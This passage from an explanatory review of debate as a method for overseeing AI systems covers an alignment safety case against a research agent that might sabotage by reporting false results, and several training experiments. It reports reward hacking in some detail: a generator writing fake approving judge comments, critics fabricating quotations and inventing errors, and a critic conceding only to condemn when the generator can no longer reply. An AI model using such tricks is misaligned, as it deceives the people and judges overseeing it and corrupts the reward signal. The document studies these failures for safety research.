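A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to connect results like these to a particular system. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how. An alignment safety case is an argument that an AI system will not choose to cause severe harm even though it could. The sketch considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

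- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The first claim, about training, needs more than a high win rate. A generator can win steadily just because its critic never learned to object, as in Lechner and colleagues' example. The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, which are assurances that training has tried a wide enough range of behaviour to find any better strategies.

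The second claim can fail because of obfuscated arguments, shared blind spots or the judge's own errors, each of which lets a false answer win even against an opponent that is doing its best. Prover-estimator debate partly protects against obfuscation, but only if a person can judge the final claim correctly.

The third claim is necessary because good behaviour in training may not carry over to new work. The prover-estimator theorems, for instance, cover only questions drawn from the same distribution as those in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep training the agent while it is in use, so the critic and the judge have to keep working too.

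The last claim limits where a developer could use the argument. Even when all its conditions hold, the prover-estimator result guarantees correct answers on most questions, not all. A developer might accept that where later experiments would expose an occasional false result, but could not rely on it where a single wrong answer would do irreversible harm.

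## Experiments that train the generator and the critic against each other

Several experiments have trained models on debate, rather than only running debates between models that were already trained. Some measure whether the judge's verdicts stay accurate during training, and others measure whether the generator's answers improve. These two measures can move in opposite directions, and a developer who plans to deploy the generator without the critic cares mostly about the generator's answers.

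### Training debaters to defend assigned answers

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain. Two copies of a small model, Llama-3-8B, defended different answers to a question about a long story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

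At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, played the debate out to the end from each, and trained the debater towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. This reward did not depend on which answer was correct. In a tournament between versions saved during training, the starting model won 31% of its debates and the final one won 67%. Judges of the final model's debates were 4 percentage points more accurate than judges of the starting model's. The researchers also trained a consultant, which faced no opponent. Training raised the rate at which it convinced the judge from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

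By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, a drop that was barely statistically significant, and mostly repeated the same quotations in its second speech. The debaters' gains also carried over to a second judge, GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges' results. For the consultant the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that it had partly learned the quirks of the judge it trained against.

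Replies to the other side seem to have contributed little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was as follows.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side sees the other's opening speech | 77% |

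Most of the improvement over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Judges were as accurate on debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for replies, as on longer ones. Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, their experiment could not show whether debate teaches a generator to answer more questions correctly.

### One model in both roles, with a weaker judge

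The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its own answer. The generator's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, while the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. Working alone, the judge model solved 66.7% of the questions held back for testing. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that but soon rose above it.

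About half of each training batch taught the model to solve problems, and the rest taught it to criticise solutions. To assign credit to individual responses, the researchers held the earlier turns fixed, sampled several versions of one turn and compared the rewards that followed. Both roles could reason before writing, but neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. The critic was penalised if its visible comments exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

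The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the generator. In the first, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the second, a program rewarded the generator for matching the correct answer, which shows roughly how well the generator could do with a perfect judge. In debate and the first alternative, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

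They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP its false acceptances and FN its false rejections. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. In the invented example from the first section, the critique would raise the MCC from 0.35 to 0.48.

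Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward rather than by doing the task better. The MCC can also fall because the generator has improved. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 20% has an MCC of 0.48 when 70% of answers are correct, but only 0.35 when 90% are. The effect is small here, since a rise in the generator's accuracy from 66% to 75% would lower that judge's MCC only from 0.49 to 0.46.

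Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose, then declined. With debate, the MCC held up much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| What the generator's reward depends on | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

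Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what the generator lost by training on a judge instead of the correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

That percentage is uncertain because it pools three runs without a critic and four with debate, but only one with the correct answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, it would be 57%. The researchers also calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

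Comparing peaks also makes training without a critic look better than it would in practice, because a developer with no answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and would probably train past that point. The more useful result is that accuracy with debate did not collapse after peaking. Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

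Kenton and colleagues matched generators against critics from slightly different points in training to see when each role was still improving. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the generator for the first 40%. After that, neither clearly got better against the other, and the two showed no sign of cycling through the same strategies.

### How each side exploited the judge

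Without a critic, the generator learned to write approving comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague knows only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the generator had to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. It answered 128, the number of possible sets of earlier letters still on the pile. It overlooked that the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it at any point in the afternoon. Counting these cases correctly gives 704. The solution also included the comment "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, but this run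 had no critic. The judge repeated the flawed argument step by step and accepted it.

The judge never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over this training and became more superficial. The tricks also worked on questions the generator had not trained on. Training on only a fifth of the data greatly reduced how well learning from correct answers carried over to new questions, but had less effect on learning to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

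Two other ways of making the judge's task easier did not help. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, and making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

With a critic present, the generator stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was flawed. Some of the critic's objections were the kind that debate is meant to produce. In one case, the generator calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that the sum of three positive numbers could be as low as about 3.62. The critic pointed out, in under 100 words, that the cubic equation with those numbers as its solutions would then have only one real solution instead of three. The judge correctly rejected the answer.

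Other objections were quibbles, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. The researchers had mostly instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward of 1 − r had overridden that instruction, and the critic rarely conceded anything and behaved the same way as one instructed to attack.

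In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie, because they keep only the generator's first answer. They were less happy with its style, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate with long objections, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this collapse, though at 150 words the critic sometimes still dominated. A short limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error, but Kenton and colleagues regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

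The critic could probably have done better. Its reward stopped rising early, but the trials with correct labels, described in the section on rewards, suggest that it had more trouble persuading this judge of the truth than recognising it. The scoring method may have added to the difficulty. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the correct answer, so even a judge who accepted the critic's objection might have had to solve the problem alone.

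### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve a problem itself. The generator hacked this judge faster. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the generator answer the critique slowed it further. With this reply, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply made no difference because that judge was already resisting hacking.

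The arguments got worse. With the weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. In its replies, the generator used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw these replies, and the generator's first answers were better.

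Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the weaker the judge, the more slowly training removed a critic's tendency to defer to false answers.

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. Accuracy started much lower than with normal instructions but rose to a similar peak, both with and without a critic. Early solutions included careless jumps in reasoning and occasionally revealed the instruction ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). Later ones were indistinguishable from normal solutions. According to the researchers, this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

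They also instructed the critic, with the weaker judge, to cause a wrong verdict every time by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The critic still invented errors after training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than with normal instructions, but the generator reached about the same peak accuracy. The critic's reward, 1 − r, helps explain this. Training discourages the critic from defending wrong solutions, because doing so lowers its reward, but not from inventing errors in correct ones, which raises it.

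These runs are a mild test of the worry that a critic might share the generator's stake in the verdict. A model following an instruction abandons it once training rewards another strategy more, while a goal acquired in earlier training might last longer. Kenton and colleagues leave such goals to future work, along with the question of how debate training affects behaviour such as deception. Their design naturally raises the question about deception, because the model they would deploy as the generator shares its weights with a critic that fabricated quotations during training.

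### When answers improve but verdicts get worse

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026. Qwen3-30B-A3B served as both generator and critic on school competition mathematics, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B served as judge. The generator's accuracy rose during debate training, ending above the level reached without a critic and below the level reached with true labels, much as in the DeepMind experiment. But the judge's verdicts became less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers.

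The critic had learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version where the critic also spoke last, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then condemned it once the generator could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that a generator can learn from a judge who is getting worse. An invented example shows how.

| | Early in training | Later |
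|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are right, if 70% of answers are correct | 78% | 55% |
| J | 0.4 | 0.3 |

J, introduced in the first section, is also the difference between the average reward for a correct answer and the average reward for a wrong one. The later judge rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer still earns 0.3 more on average than a wrong one. Training compares the generator's attempts at the same question, so it still favours the correct ones. A critic that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change that comparison. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, J falls to zero and training no longer favours correct answers. This may have happened in DeepMind's runs without an output limit.

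This experiment is weaker evidence than DeepMind's. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the training methods gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems before training, and suspect this is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words).

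In both experiments, a critic with a reward of 1 − r learned to raise spurious objections, but the harm to the judge's verdicts differed. DeepMind's word limit and its stronger judge are both possible reasons. Both fit DeepMind's own runs, in which accuracy collapsed without the limit and the judge's verdicts were less robust when the researchers weakened the judge.

### Choosing from many samples instead of training

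Reinforcement learning is expensive, and it changes both models at once, which makes it hard to tell what the critic's training contributes. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute that leaves the models unchanged. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions from a model, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The longer version produces about 52,500 texts per question, at a cost of roughly $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model then judged the exchanges.

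To imitate a generator that has trained to win, the group calculated what would happen if it drew n of its solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of keeping the solution with rank k is

(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% to 18%. The same method strengthens the critic by favouring the critiques that leave the generator with the lowest score. The group could therefore strengthen either the generator or the critic while holding the other fixed.

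The experiment used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right but usually got wrong. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs that a computer can check). On the programming questions without a critic, stronger selection convinced the judge more often but picked fewer correct programs. On the puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

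Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programs and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. The group also gave the generator as much extra thinking as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference on average. With so few questions, the group could easily have missed a small effect, so it does not conclude that a stronger critic is useless. Stronger selection helped on five of the ten programming questions because the best critiques contained a worked example on which the program failed. It did harm on another question, where even the best critiques found no such example.

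A critique can win even when it contains an error. In one case, the task was to calculate how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a branching network. For the smallest network with two branches, the critic calculated an answer of 4, while the program gave 6. The critique completely persuaded the judge. The correct value is 5, so both the program and the critic's calculation were wrong.

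A follow-up comment on the group's post distinguished two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of how good a solution is, had a large effect on accuracy. Picking out the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

### Checking the critic's claim outside the debate

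A critic benefits from a spurious objection only if the judge believes it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the persuadable judge with an outside check. The critic has to name one specific problem, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and the check tests whether the claim is true, however confidently the critic states it. If the claim holds up, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0. If not, the rewards are reversed.

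The method rests on a simple observation. An answer that must meet many requirements is correct only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

(1 if every requirement is met, otherwise 0) = the lowest score on any single requirement.

If the critic always found a failing requirement when there was one, there would be no need to check the others. The generator and critic started as copies of the same model, so the critic was no more capable than the generator at the start.

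In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct statements rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every statement reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. The improvement depended on the outside check. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones for the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy ended slightly below where it started.

Wu and colleagues also compared a critic that kept training with one that stayed fixed. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

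| | Correct statements per biography | False statements per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that kept training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training against the fixed critic produced a higher share of correct statements, but the researchers call this superficial because the generator achieved it by saying less. That criticism is fair if readers want informative biographies, but the fixed critic did slightly better for readers who mainly want to avoid falsehoods.

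The fixed critic became easier to satisfy. Soon, about 81% of the statements it challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept training. On programming tasks, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while the other critic's share stayed above 39%. The earlier example of selection during training would predict this decline.

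The effect on the programs themselves was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the generator's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the one that kept training, a difference of two problems between the two critics.

### Does the critic have to keep learning?

The two groups that used a language model as judge disagree about whether the critic must be trained alongside the generator. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debates with fixed critics did about as well as training without a critic, or worse, and conclude that training both together is essential. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was enough on most questions. If Arcadia Alignment is right, critique assistance would provide most of the benefit of debate without the cost and instability of training two opponents.

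| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result with a fixed critic | No better than having no critic | About as good as a strengthened critic | Large gain on biographies, small gain on programs |
| Pressure on the generator | Many steps of reinforcement learning | Choosing the best of up to 20 samples | Several rounds of training |
| Generator | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without private reasoning | Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
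| Tasks | Contest mathematics | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs | Biographies and programs |
| Who settles the dispute | A weaker model | A weaker model | An outside check |
| Evidence on fixed critics | Preliminary runs, no published figures | 28 questions | 50 test biographies and 164 programming problems |

The difference in optimization pressure is an obvious explanation. Choosing among samples can only select from answers the model already gives, one question at a time. Reinforcement learning can teach the model a trick that works on every question, as when DeepMind's generator learned to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic might therefore cope with selection among samples but fail under reinforcement learning.

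But that explanation cannot be complete. A fixed critic that eventually fails should still help for a while, as it did for Wu and colleagues, but DeepMind's fixed critics apparently did not raise accuracy above training without a critic. Two details of the experiments might explain this.

Arcadia Alignment scored each solution by averaging over its 50 critiques, even when testing an unstrengthened critic. DeepMind's training used one critique per solution. According to the follow-up comment, averaging had a large effect, so Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic may have looked good because its reward was much less noisy.

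Arcadia Alignment also forbade its critic to concede, whereas DeepMind's usual prompt told the critic to confirm solutions that seemed correct. A critic in training soon stopped conceding because conceding lost it reward. A fixed critic with the same prompt would have kept approving wrong solutions whose errors it missed. Kenton and colleagues do not say which prompt their fixed critics had, so this is a guess.

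To settle the question, somebody would have to train the same generator on the same problems under five conditions:

- no critic;
- a fixed critic that writes one critique per solution;
- a fixed critic whose scores are averaged over many critiques;
- a critic that trains for a while and is then fixed;
- a critic that trains throughout.

All the critics would need the same instructions and a similar computing budget, and each condition would need several runs. Training would also have to continue well past the point where the generator without a critic starts to hack the judge, because a fixed critic is most likely to fail then. The fourth condition is worth including because DeepMind's critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training, so the generator may have spent the rest of training against a critic that was hardly changing.

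If averaging over many critiques closed the gap, developers could use their compute to sample more critiques instead of training the critic further. If accuracy rose and then fell with every fixed critic but held steady with the co-trained critic, they would have to keep training the critic for as long as they trained the generator.
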